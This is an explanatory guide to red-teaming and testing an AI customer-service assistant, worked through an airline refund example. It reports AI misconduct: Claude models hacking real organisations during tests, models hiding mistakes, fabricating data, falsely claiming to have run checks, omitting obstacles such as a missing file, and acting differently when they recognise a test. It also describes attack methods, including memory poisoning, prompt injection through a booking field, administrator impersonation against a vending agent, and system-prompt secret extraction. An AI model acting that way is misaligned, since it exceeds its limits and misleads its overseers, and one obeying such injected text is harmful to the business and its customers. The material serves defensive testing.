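In October 2026, a security test of Anthropic turned into a public dispute. Cathedral, a startup whose four founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, and did not go through Anthropic's model, Claude.

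Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

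The two companies also disagree about the rules. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and rewards them for finding weaknesses. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing, and of overstating the national security implications. Cathedral replies that it kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice.

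Both accounts of the timing may be right if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. A tester's log should therefore include failed attempts, because they show which defences held and how much effort the whole attack took. Outside observers had little chance of settling the rest of the dispute in late October, when Cathedral's report was still a draft and nobody had named the software or the flaws. Both companies also have a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI-driven security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But Anthropic confirms that outsiders got into its business systems, and a test of Claude alone would not have found that route.

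The airline may have a similar weakness if its assistant's conversations end up in a customer-service program run by another company. A flaw in that program would expose them all without anyone having to trick the model. The testers should add the program to the map. They may also need its owner's permission to test it, because the airline can't authorise an attack on another company's servers.

AI models can also stray beyond the agreed target during a test. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests. The airline's copy therefore needs to be cut off from the live payment service and other companies' systems before anyone attacks the assistant.

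### Persistence

After breaking into an ordinary system, a tester checks whether an attacker could keep access, for example by creating a new account that would still work after the stolen password was changed. NeuralTrust explains that in an AI application, the tester also checks whether a compromise can outlast a single chat by corrupting the agent's memory or tools. This phase includes escalation, which means pushing the system into actions it should not be allowed to take.

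Suppose a customer falsely tells the airline assistant that a supervisor has approved her refund. The assistant declines to pay but saves a note that she claims to have a supervisor's approval. When the notes grow too long, the model shortens this one to "refund approved by supervisor". Her next conversation then starts with the false claim recorded as fact in the airline's files, so the assistant may pay the refund it previously refused. A test that ended after the first conversation would miss this.

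To test for this, the tester can plant a harmless but recognisable sentence, close the conversation, and check whether the sentence influences a new conversation. The tester should repeat the check after the application summarises its notes, and again from a second test account. If each customer has a separate memory, the planted text should affect only the account that wrote it. Text planted in the policy library could reach anyone who asks about the same subject.

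A booking's special-requests field also keeps its contents until somebody edits them, and other software may read them. If the airline gives its check-in staff an assistant that summarises bookings, an instruction a customer planted in that field could reach a model with more powerful tools than the one in the public chat.

The tester should save the memory's contents before and after each conversation, with the account and time, and record which later conversations read the planted text. Restarting the model will not remove this text, because it is stored in a database. The tester has to delete every planted entry and any summaries made from it, then confirm that new conversations no longer show its influence.

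### Impact assessment

Conventional testers measure impact by what an attacker could reach or change. They usually stop once they have shown that an attack works, for example by opening one customer record instead of copying the whole database. Testers of an AI application also have to consider what the assistant could be led to do or say. NeuralTrust's account of this phase covers the data exposed, how far the damage could spread, and a severity rating.

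In the refund fraud, if the model requests the refund in one run out of five, a fraudster who tries once on each of 500 bookings can expect to take roughly $20,000 (0.2 × 500 × $200). Better training might cut the rate to one in fifty and the expected loss to $2,000. But if nothing limits his attempts, he can keep trying until almost every booking has been refunded. The loss then approaches $100,000 at either rate, although it takes longer at the lower one.

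The tester must therefore find out how many attempts the airline allows, whether one booking can receive several refunds, and how soon somebody would notice. LevelBlue includes detection in its red-team assessments, and a penetration tester can at least compare the times of the attacks and any alarms. Alarms on the copy may not alert anyone, so the smaller test on the live service is a good opportunity to make this comparison.

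Some harm does not appear in the payment records. If an attacker alters a policy passage, the assistant may give the same false answer to hundreds of customers, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that the airline could have to honour that answer or compensate the customers. The evidence should therefore include what the assistant told people, as well as the records it read and the money it paid.

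### How these tests go wrong

Testing a model without its connected tools and data sources produces both false alarms and missed attacks. A model with no tools may output a message confirming a $200 refund when no payment has taken place. The same model may refuse every request typed into the chat but issue the refund when the instruction arrives in a booking, a channel the tester never connected. LevelBlue describes a related failure, checklist testing, in which testers run through known categories of attack without understanding how the system works. A generic checklist will not include details such as the airline's fare rules.

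LevelBlue also warns against stunts, such as a clever prompt or an isolated jailbreak that demonstrates no meaningful risk. Even when an output is more worrying, the tester needs to repeat the test before they can explain it. Suppose the assistant pays one undeserved refund on the copy after reading an injected instruction. The tester should repeat the conversation, perhaps 20 times, and then run it another 20 times with the instruction removed. If the assistant pays four more refunds with the instruction and none without it, the instruction is probably the cause. If it pays about as often without the instruction, the airline needs a different fix, because the assistant pays undeserved refunds even without an injection. If the refund never happens again, the tester should still report it, but note that it occurred once in 21 runs.

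To repeat a run, the tester needs a full record of the original:

- the exact model version, with the temperature and other settings
- the system prompt and the tool definitions
- everything else the model received, including policy passages and memory notes
- each tool call and its result
- the account, the time and the number of earlier attempts

The model version is easy to overlook. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name and later change the version behind that name. If the tester records only the general name in March and the same attack fails in May, the airline will not know whether its repair worked or the supplier changed the version.

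## Generating attacks and edge cases automatically

The airline's testers have 24 combinations of text channel and tool to check. Trying 20 wordings for each combination, and repeating each wording 20 times, would take 9,600 runs, far more than a small team can do by hand in two weeks. Programs can write the messages, send them and record the results. These programs differ mainly in how much they use the result of one attempt to choose the next.

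### Replaying known probes

A scanner sends a stock of known attacks and checks each response for a known kind of failure. Network testers have used scanners such as Nmap for decades, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes garak, a free program, as doing something similar for applications built on language models. It has more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts aimed at particular weaknesses, such as prompt injection, data leakage or hallucination. A scan works as follows:

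1. A connector links garak to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete application with tools.
2. A probe supplies the prompts. The tester can have garak paraphrase, translate or encode them first.
3. Garak sends each prompt several times, five by default.
4. Detectors check each response for the failure that the probe is looking for, and garak reports the failure rate.

Some detectors search for keywords and others are trained classifiers, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). A keyword search is fast but can miss a failure expressed in unexpected words. Five repeats of each attack are too few to catch those that work only occasionally.

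The main advantage of a scanner is that the airline can run the same scan after every change and compare the results. But the scanner's probes do not cover the airline's fare rules, and a model's supplier may have trained the model to resist attacks that anyone can download. Garak does somewhat more than replay known attacks. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a log of successful attacks that the program uses to generate new ones, and the current version includes some probes that adapt to the target.

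### Scripting whole conversations

Many attacks need more than one message. PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft's AI red team, lets testers build a conversation from stored prompts, converters that transform them, connections to targets, and scorers that assess the replies. An "attack" in PyRIT is the component that joins these parts.

For a multi-turn attack, the tester states an objective, and a chat model playing the attacker writes a message. PyRIT sends the message to the target, and a scorer decides whether the reply meets the objective. If not, the attacking model keeps writing new messages until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. Microsoft reports that these attacks tend to work better than single messages when the target keeps track of the conversation, as the airline's assistant does.

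The airline's tester might set the objective as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, with a limit of ten turns. The scorer should check the payment database on the copy as well as the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers can easily add their own targets and techniques, and that running attacks at scale helps testers estimate how likely a failure is.

The two tools increasingly overlap. PyRIT added techniques from garak in version 1.0.0, released on July 24, 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Microsoft also offers a hosted service that runs more than 20 of PyRIT's attack strategies, for companies that do not want to build their own (Microsoft, 2025).

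### Attackers that learn from replies

PyRIT usually uses a general-purpose model as the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically for this role, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computing power as the final training stage of its recent production models.

GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting private data, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a search result. It drafts an attack in a file and tries it on the target. It receives a record of some or all of what the target did, often with the probability of each word and the verdicts of automated judges. It edits the file and tries again until it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. Automated checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider could not reach.

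Feedback makes an attacker's attempts more likely to succeed. In one test, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often by revising its attempts than by making the same number of independent ones, particularly over many attempts.

During training, OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them while finishing their original tasks. When the attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding varied defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight. The airline therefore cannot assume that attacks developed against another model are a fair test of its own model.

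OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. By impersonating an administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The airline's assistant similarly receives untrusted messages and has authority over money.

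The attacking model does not have to be this large. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) applied a similar idea to Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, and trained it to generate attacks for new goals described in plain language. The evidence is weaker because the researchers used other models and garak's detectors, rather than people, to judge which attacks had succeeded, and tested the attacker against only three targets.

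### A planted secret as proof

Testers can avoid many disputes about whether an attack succeeded by planting something for the attacker to find. In a capture-the-flag contest, participants prove that they broke in by bringing back a secret, the flag. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) used this method in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. Their audit, Nevan, covered 363 models available through OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many suppliers.

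The researchers put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, talked to the model as an ordinary user and tried to get the code. A capture counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply. The software hid the code from the agent, so the agent could not recognise it or carry it from one conversation to another.

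| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Code captured | 296 |
| Code not captured | 50 |
| Discarded, for example because the model was unavailable or did not produce text | 17 |
| Total in the audit | 363 |

The agent captured the code from 82% of the list, or 86% of the models that it could test. It also captured the code from four models released after the researchers had finalized the list, bringing the total to 300 captures. It added 59 captures during one unattended run of about five and a half hours.

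A capture proves that a model put a user's request above its system instruction at least once. It does not show how often that would happen, because the researchers usually moved on after the first success. It also does not prove that the model would leak a credit card number, since that request might trigger other safeguards. The 50 remaining models resisted everything the agent tried, but another attacker might succeed. Checking for an exact match also misses a code that the model reveals in pieces or in an altered form.

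Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts. The airline can adapt the method to its own data by adding an invented passenger with a unique passport number to the copy of its booking system. If that number appears in another customer's chat, the tester has proof of a leak without exposing a real passenger.

### Searching for new behaviour

Besides the failures an attacker would aim for, a tester may want to find ones that nobody thought of. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it reaches a branch of the code that no earlier input reached, and uses it as the starting point for further changes. The search gradually reaches rarely used parts of the program.

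Counting branches is of little use for a language model, which runs much the same code whether its answer is right or wrong, so the fuzzer needs another definition of new behaviour. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two for applications in which several agents work together. One counts the actions each agent takes, including tool calls, and the other counts the paths a task can take between agents.

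FLARE first has a language model read the application's code, prompts and tool descriptions, then write down what each agent should do and list the possible actions and paths. In an application that makes short videos, for example, a script writer agent hands over to voice actor and graphic designer agents, and a director agent then assembles the result. If the voice actor and designer can work in either order, there are two valid paths to cover. The listed actions also include undesirable ones, such as continuing to loop after the job is done.

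The fuzzer then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a starting case, consisting of a user's task, the agents' settings and their initial order.
2. It may change an agent's temperature, replace its underlying model, or change the order if the application allows it. The task stays fixed, because changing it would also change the correct result.
3. It runs the case and uses a language model to match the log to the listed actions and paths.
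4. If the run covers something new, the fuzzer becomes more likely to choose that starting case and type of change again. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to do so.

When time runs out, one model compares the logs with the expected behaviour and another reviews the failures it reports.

Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications. It covered 96.9% of the paths between agents, compared with 87.4% for the best of three other fuzzers, but its coverage of individual actions was only about one percentage point higher. The 61 failures it reported included five crashes, 25 cases of an agent doing its task wrongly, such as analysing property in Milan when its instructions specified Rome, and 16 faulty or missing tool calls. The other fuzzers each found between two and six crashes but none of the other failures.

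In one application, a workflow designer, all four fuzzers ran every line and branch of the code, but only FLARE reported the five failures that did not cause a crash. This is good evidence that code coverage is a poor guide to how agents behave. It is weaker evidence for FLARE's search method, because the other fuzzers could not recognise a wrong answer. The number of failures reported also depends on the model that does the checking. FLARE reported 56 failures besides crashes with GPT-4.1 and 67 with Gemini 3 Pro. The applications had only 80 to 550 lines of code, and some failures may occur only with a substituted model that the developer would never use.

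The airline has a single agent, so its fuzzer could count sequences of tool calls instead. Four tools allow 84 different sequences of one to three calls. An input that leads the assistant from the booking lookup to a refund without a policy search would be worth keeping. The fuzzer should rerun that input before relying on it, because the model may have made those calls by chance.

### Edge cases without an attacker

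An edge case is a legitimate but unusual input. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful output probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most research assumes an attacker. Customers produce such inputs all the time, and testers can generate them in families:

| Family | Example for the airline | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "My plans fell through" instead of "I want to cancel" | The assistant offers sympathy but no refund |
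| Reordered constraints | The customer gives her price limit before her travel dates | The assistant ignores the limit |
| Contradictory constraints | She wants the cheapest fare and a full refund if she cancels, but no fare offers both | It meets one demand and does not mention the other |
| Irrelevant detail | She describes a wedding and what it cost | It uses the wrong amount |
| Odd dates and units | She writes "03/04", or gives her bag's weight in pounds | It applies the wrong deadline or baggage fee |
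| Very long input | She pastes in months of emails | Her request or a policy passage no longer fits in the model's input |
| Mixed languages | She writes in Spanish and quotes an English fare rule | It misreads the rule |
| Mid-task correction | After the booking lookup, she says she meant her return flight | It changes the outbound flight |

Researchers have documented some of these failures. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a sentence about cats to mathematics problems led some models to get them wrong. One of the fuzzers that Hui and colleagues compared with FLARE crashed an application by overfilling the model's input.

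The evidence on languages is mixed. In Nevan, 170 of the 300 captures involved a language other than English, but the agent tried such requests early, when many easy models were still on the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals learned from safety training in English carried over surprisingly well. They were less sure about languages with little training text. The airline should therefore test the languages its customers use.

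### Metamorphic tests of a refund

Generating thousands of unusual requests also means that somebody has to know the right answer to each. Metamorphic testing reduces this work by comparing the answers to related inputs. For example, a tester may not know the shortest walking route between two stations, but knows that it should be equally long in both directions. For the airline, the tester changes a request in a known way and checks that the outcome changes only as it should.

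Suppose the airline gives a full refund to anyone who cancels within 24 hours of booking. At 9 a.m. on June 5, a customer asks to cancel a $180 ticket for June 12 that she bought the previous afternoon. The assistant should ask her to confirm, cancel the booking, and make one payment of $180 to her original card. The tester then tries five variants:

| Variant | Change to the request | What must stay the same | What may or must differ |
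|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | She says her plans fell through and asks for her money back | The cancellation, the amount, the card and the single payment | The wording of the reply |
| Irrelevant detail | She adds that her hotel has refunded her $240 | The cancellation and the $180 payment | The assistant may acknowledge the hotel |
| Odd date | She gives the flight date as 12/06 | The assistant cancels only the June 12 flight and pays $180 | It may ask which date she means |
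| Mixed languages | She writes half of the message in Spanish | The cancellation and the $180 payment | The language of the reply |
| Mid-task correction | When asked to confirm, she says she meant another ticket, which she bought three weeks ago and which is non-refundable | The first booking remains active | The assistant must make no payment |

The tester compares the booking and payment databases rather than the replies, because two correct replies can use different words. The tester must reset the copy's databases and clock before each run. Otherwise, the first cancellation would affect later runs, and the 24-hour limit might pass during the test.

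Testers need repeated runs here too. Suppose the assistant handles the original request correctly in 19 of 20 runs, the paraphrase in 18, and the version with the hotel in 11. The paraphrase result could easily be chance. But if the hotel made no difference, a gap as large as 19 to 11 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the tester should investigate.

An assistant that refuses every refund would pass a consistency check, because it would treat the original and the first four variants alike. To catch this, the tester needs at least one request with a known answer, such as the original here. A person also needs to check some variants, because paraphrasing can change a request's meaning. If a model turns "I want to cancel" into "I may have to cancel", the assistant would be right to refuse the refund.

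When demands contradict each other, there may be no single correct outcome to preserve. The tester can instead swap their order and check that the assistant points out the conflict either way.

### People and programs compared

Human and automated testing are difficult to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open contests attract many beginners, so comparing a program with the average participant makes human testers look weak. Programs may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, so their success rate per attempt can look poor even when they find more failures in less time.

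*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Participants who used any automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, and manual ones eight. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, and automated ones 11.6 minutes.

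These figures do not show that automation caused the whole difference in success. People who can write an attack script may be better testers to begin with, and they have little reason to script a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute, which also makes manual work look faster. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, yet in their data mixed approaches succeeded less often (63.1%) than automation alone (76.9%). Participants may have mixed methods mostly on challenges where one method had already failed. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the contest platform.

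*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, in which an automated search and a team of three experts were allowed the same number of queries to one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The search found 47 confirmed weaknesses across all six categories in the study, while the experts found 12 and missed one category.

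The search cost about $12.50 per weakness for computing and model access. That figure does not appear to include the time of the experts who checked the findings, which could easily cost more. Budgets also differ when a program and a person are given the same number of queries, because the program can send hundreds while the person is thinking about one.

Programs can find new attacks as well as repeat old ones. Wei and colleagues classed 12 of their 47 findings as new patterns. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested human-made attacks from the research literature and attacks that an AI agent proposed on Llama-3.1-70B. The human-made attacks succeeded 75% of the time and the agent's attacks 78%. Using both raised the rate to 82% in the paper's table, although its text gives 86%.

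GPT-Red also found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human red-teamers did. But people had designed those scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise leave people to decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses across a system and define new kinds of harm. At the airline, a program could attack through the special-requests field only after a person had noticed that check-in staff read it through a second assistant.

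Automated searches tend to repeat themselves unless their designers prevent it, so a narrow search can still find many weaknesses. When Wei and colleagues removed the rule that rewarded variety, the number of weaknesses found fell from 47 to 39, the new patterns from 12 to six, and the categories covered from six to four. When they kept that rule but removed the requirement to cover every category, the search found 44 weaknesses in only two categories.

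The airline should group successful attacks by the channel they used, the tool they reached and the check that failed. If 400 differently worded messages in the special-requests field all produce refunds because the payment service does not check the fare rules, they count as one finding. The tester should keep a few of the messages for retesting and spend the remaining runs on other channels.

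## Testing for hallucination

A penetration tester who gets one undeserved refund out of the airline assistant has found a serious flaw, because a fraudster can repeat the attack until it works. The airline learns much less from one invented baggage fee. Hallucinations also occur on ordinary questions, without an attacker, so a red team will almost certainly find some, but its search won't show whether the assistant misleads one customer in ten or one in ten thousand.

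Reports of real incidents have the same limit. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin's *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026). Such failures happen in practice, but how alarming six of them are depends on whether the models performed a thousand tasks or a billion.

Tests built from known failures do not measure how often a model hallucinates in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error, and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. The test compares the two models fairly, but OpenAI warns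 that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that error rates in normal use should be much lower.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and left out the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot work out the margin of error.

### Sampling ordinary questions

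To estimate how often the assistant hallucinates, the testers need a random sample of real customer questions. The airline can draw it from the assistant's logs or, before launch, from emails and call-centre transcripts, after removing personal details. The testers put each question to the copy of the service. Staff who know the fare rules write down the right answer before they see the assistant's reply, so that a fluent mistake does not sway them. As with rare attacks, 300 tries without a failure suggest the true rate is below 1%.

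For this purpose, asking 300 different questions once is more useful than asking 60 questions five times each, because an assistant that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Schwartz and colleagues point out that it is hard to design benchmark tasks that elicit hallucinations naturally, a problem that using real questions avoids.

The staff have to record whether each answer is right and whether the retrieved passages support it. The assistant might give the correct cabin-bag limit from memory when retrieval has found nothing. That answer is true today, but the assistant would probably repeat it after the airline changed the limit. The assistant might also accurately quote an outdated policy page. The customer then gets a false answer, but the airline needs to fix the library rather than the model.

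### Why models guess

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. People who write about baggage fees, for example, usually state a fee and rarely say they don't know it. So even when the model hasn't learned the fee, its most likely continuation still states one.

Scoring can reinforce the habit of guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will favour models that guess.

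A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining a better choice than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The scheme depends on the model estimating its own chances accurately, because a model that is confidently wrong will answer anyway.

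The application can also make hallucination more likely. The airline's system prompt may tell the assistant always to be helpful, and retrieval often returns the closest passages even if none answers the question. OpenAI treats misleading reports about a model's work as a plausible sign of a broader tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other concerns.

### Questions with a known answer

Some situations can lead a model to guess but appear too rarely in a random sample to study. Testers can create these situations on purpose, and they know the right answer because they built the case.

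A question with a false premise assumes something untrue, such as "How do I book the lounge visit that comes with my economy ticket?" To write one, the tester changes one element of a real rule and has the policy's owner confirm that no such benefit exists. The assistant should correct the customer. If it explains how to book the visit, it has hallucinated. Each of these questions needs a matching one with a true premise, such as the same question about a business-class ticket that does include the lounge. Otherwise, an assistant that contradicts every customer would get a perfect score.

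The tester can create a question with no answer in the library by choosing one that the library answers and removing the relevant passage from the copy. The tester must also find and remove other passages that give the same rule, since fare conditions tend to appear in several places. The assistant should say that it can't find the rule and offer to pass the customer to a member of staff. If it gives the right answer anyway, it may be relying on its training. The tester can check by restoring the passage with a changed number, for example a 21 kg baggage limit instead of 23 kg. An assistant that still answers 23 kg is ignoring the library.

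To test how the assistant handles conflicting documents, the tester gives it both last year's and this year's refund policies. Before the test, the policy's owner at the airline states in writing which one applies. If both are dated, the assistant should follow the current one. If neither is dated, it should tell the customer that the documents disagree. The tester should run each case with the passages in both orders, in case the assistant follows whichever comes first.

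Asking an assistant for a source lets testers check a vague claim in stages. A program can confirm that the cited document exists and contains the quoted words. A person then has to judge whether those words support the answer, because the assistant may quote a real passage about cancellations to justify a false statement about delays.

A tester can detect some hallucinations without an answer key by asking the same question repeatedly. If the assistant gives the refund deadline as 24 hours in six runs and 48 hours in four, at least four of the ten answers are wrong. The tester compares the deadlines rather than the wording, and can also paraphrase the question, as in the metamorphic tests of the refund. But agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct, because a model that has learned a false rule may repeat it every time. The tester still has to check any answer that matters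 against the policy.

### A small test of the airline assistant

Suppose the testers draw 400 customer questions at random. Staff find that the policy library contains answers to 360 of them and nothing on the other 40. The testers run all 400 questions twice, once with the current system prompt and once with a revised prompt that includes an instruction to hand the customer to a person when the library does not contain the answer.

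| Prompt and type of question | Correct | Wrong | Handed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt, answer in library | 324 | 18 | 18 | 360 |
| Current prompt, no answer in library | 0 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Revised prompt, answer in library | 290 | 8 | 62 | 360 |
| Revised prompt, no answer in library | 0 | 3 | 37 | 40 |

With the current prompt, the assistant gives 30 wrong answers out of 400, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.3% to 10.5%. The 40 questions with no answer in the library are a tenth of the sample but account for 12 of the 30 errors, so adding the missing passages would probably help more than choosing a better model.

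The revised prompt reduces wrong answers from 30 to 11, but it also reduces correct answers from 324 to 290 and raises handovers from 46 to 99. The airline would reject it if it counted only correct answers. With 19 fewer wrong answers and 53 more handovers, the revised prompt saves money if a wrong answer costs, on average, more than about 2.8 times as much as a handover. If a handover takes $5 of staff time, that is about $14. Many wrong answers cost nothing, because the customer never acts on them, but the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* cost $650.88 in damages, which would pay for about 130 handovers.

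Sorting the 62 unnecessary handovers by subject can help show their cause. If most involve one subject, such as pets, the passages on it may be badly written or hard to retrieve. If they are spread evenly across subjects, the new instruction is probably too cautious.

### Missing files and empty results

An assistant may also have to answer when one of its tools has failed. To test this, the tester makes a booking lookup return nothing, or removes a file that the task depends on, and checks the assistant's final message against the tool's log. If the lookup returned no booking and the assistant gives a departure time that appears nowhere else in its input, it made the time up.

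OpenAI runs a simple version of this test by giving a model a task that would normally require a web search when the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A related test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the model's work, such as a claim that it ran a check when it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, tested later on slightly updated versions of the tests, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of nearly 16 in the search test and nearly eight in the coding test.

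The next release did not continue the trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's summary that both models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether models act as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, it could omit obstacles more often in normal use than in these tests.

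An assistant can fail to report a fault without hallucinating. For example, it may be asked to summarise a customer's four complaints but be unable to open the fourth file. If it summarises the other three and doesn't mention the fault, it may have written nothing false. It has hallucinated if it says the summary covers all four. Customers and staff will act on either version in the same way, so the tester should record separately whether the message contains a false statement and whether it mentions the fault.

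OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra left out the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in OpenAI's own products, so their results describe the model rather than any finished application. The airline has written its own system prompt, so it would need to run the test with that prompt in place. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because a newer version may report failures less reliably.

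### Invented software packages

Most hallucinations harm only the person who believes them, but attackers can exploit some. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names, and any programmer who follows the model's advice will then download it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) attributes the term for this attack, "slopsquatting", to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

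The attacker can collect invented names by asking a model for code, without contacting the victim or breaking into the supplier's systems. The airline's developers could be exposed if they used a coding assistant to build the refund tool. Its customers face a similar risk if the support assistant invents a web address for refund claims, because a fraudster could buy that address and collect card numbers.

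*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes the first large-scale study of package hallucination. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses:

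| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The five models invented package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with public weights, was no longer far behind the others, but smaller open models might still do much worse. GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per package mentioned but the best rate per response, because it refused or produced no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Among its responses with usable code, about 3.1% included an invented package, compared with about 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is a little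 unfair to GPT-5.4-mini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

The choice of prompts also had a large effect. Prompts taken from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, led to invented names in 2.3% or 3.1% of mentions, depending on the set. Prompts written by a language model led to 4.8% or 5.4%. Churilov concludes that rates from curated prompts are a lower bound on the rate in real use. That would follow only if real requests are at least as unusual as the synthetic ones, which the study did not test. The gap is a reason for the airline to estimate its error rate from real questions and use generated ones to find failures.

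It can be hard to tell whether a package exists, and Churilov had to correct the results of earlier versions of the study. Those versions had counted some correct code as hallucination because the name that a Python program uses to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. They had also relied on outdated lists of packages. In November, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's response. The corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

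*Names Can Hurt* (2026) had a similar problem with coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its detection program classed 179 of 823 package mentions, or 21.7%, as hallucinated. Only half of those were absent from PyPI, which would make the rate about 11%. The rest existed but had suspicious descriptions, and many had names resembling those of well-known packages.

A package whose name exists in the registry may still be unsafe, because attackers register invented names. A checker that only looks for the name in the registry will flag the package while it is missing and harmless, but pass it once somebody has filled it with malware. The airline's developers would be safer checking each recommendation against a list of packages they have already approved.

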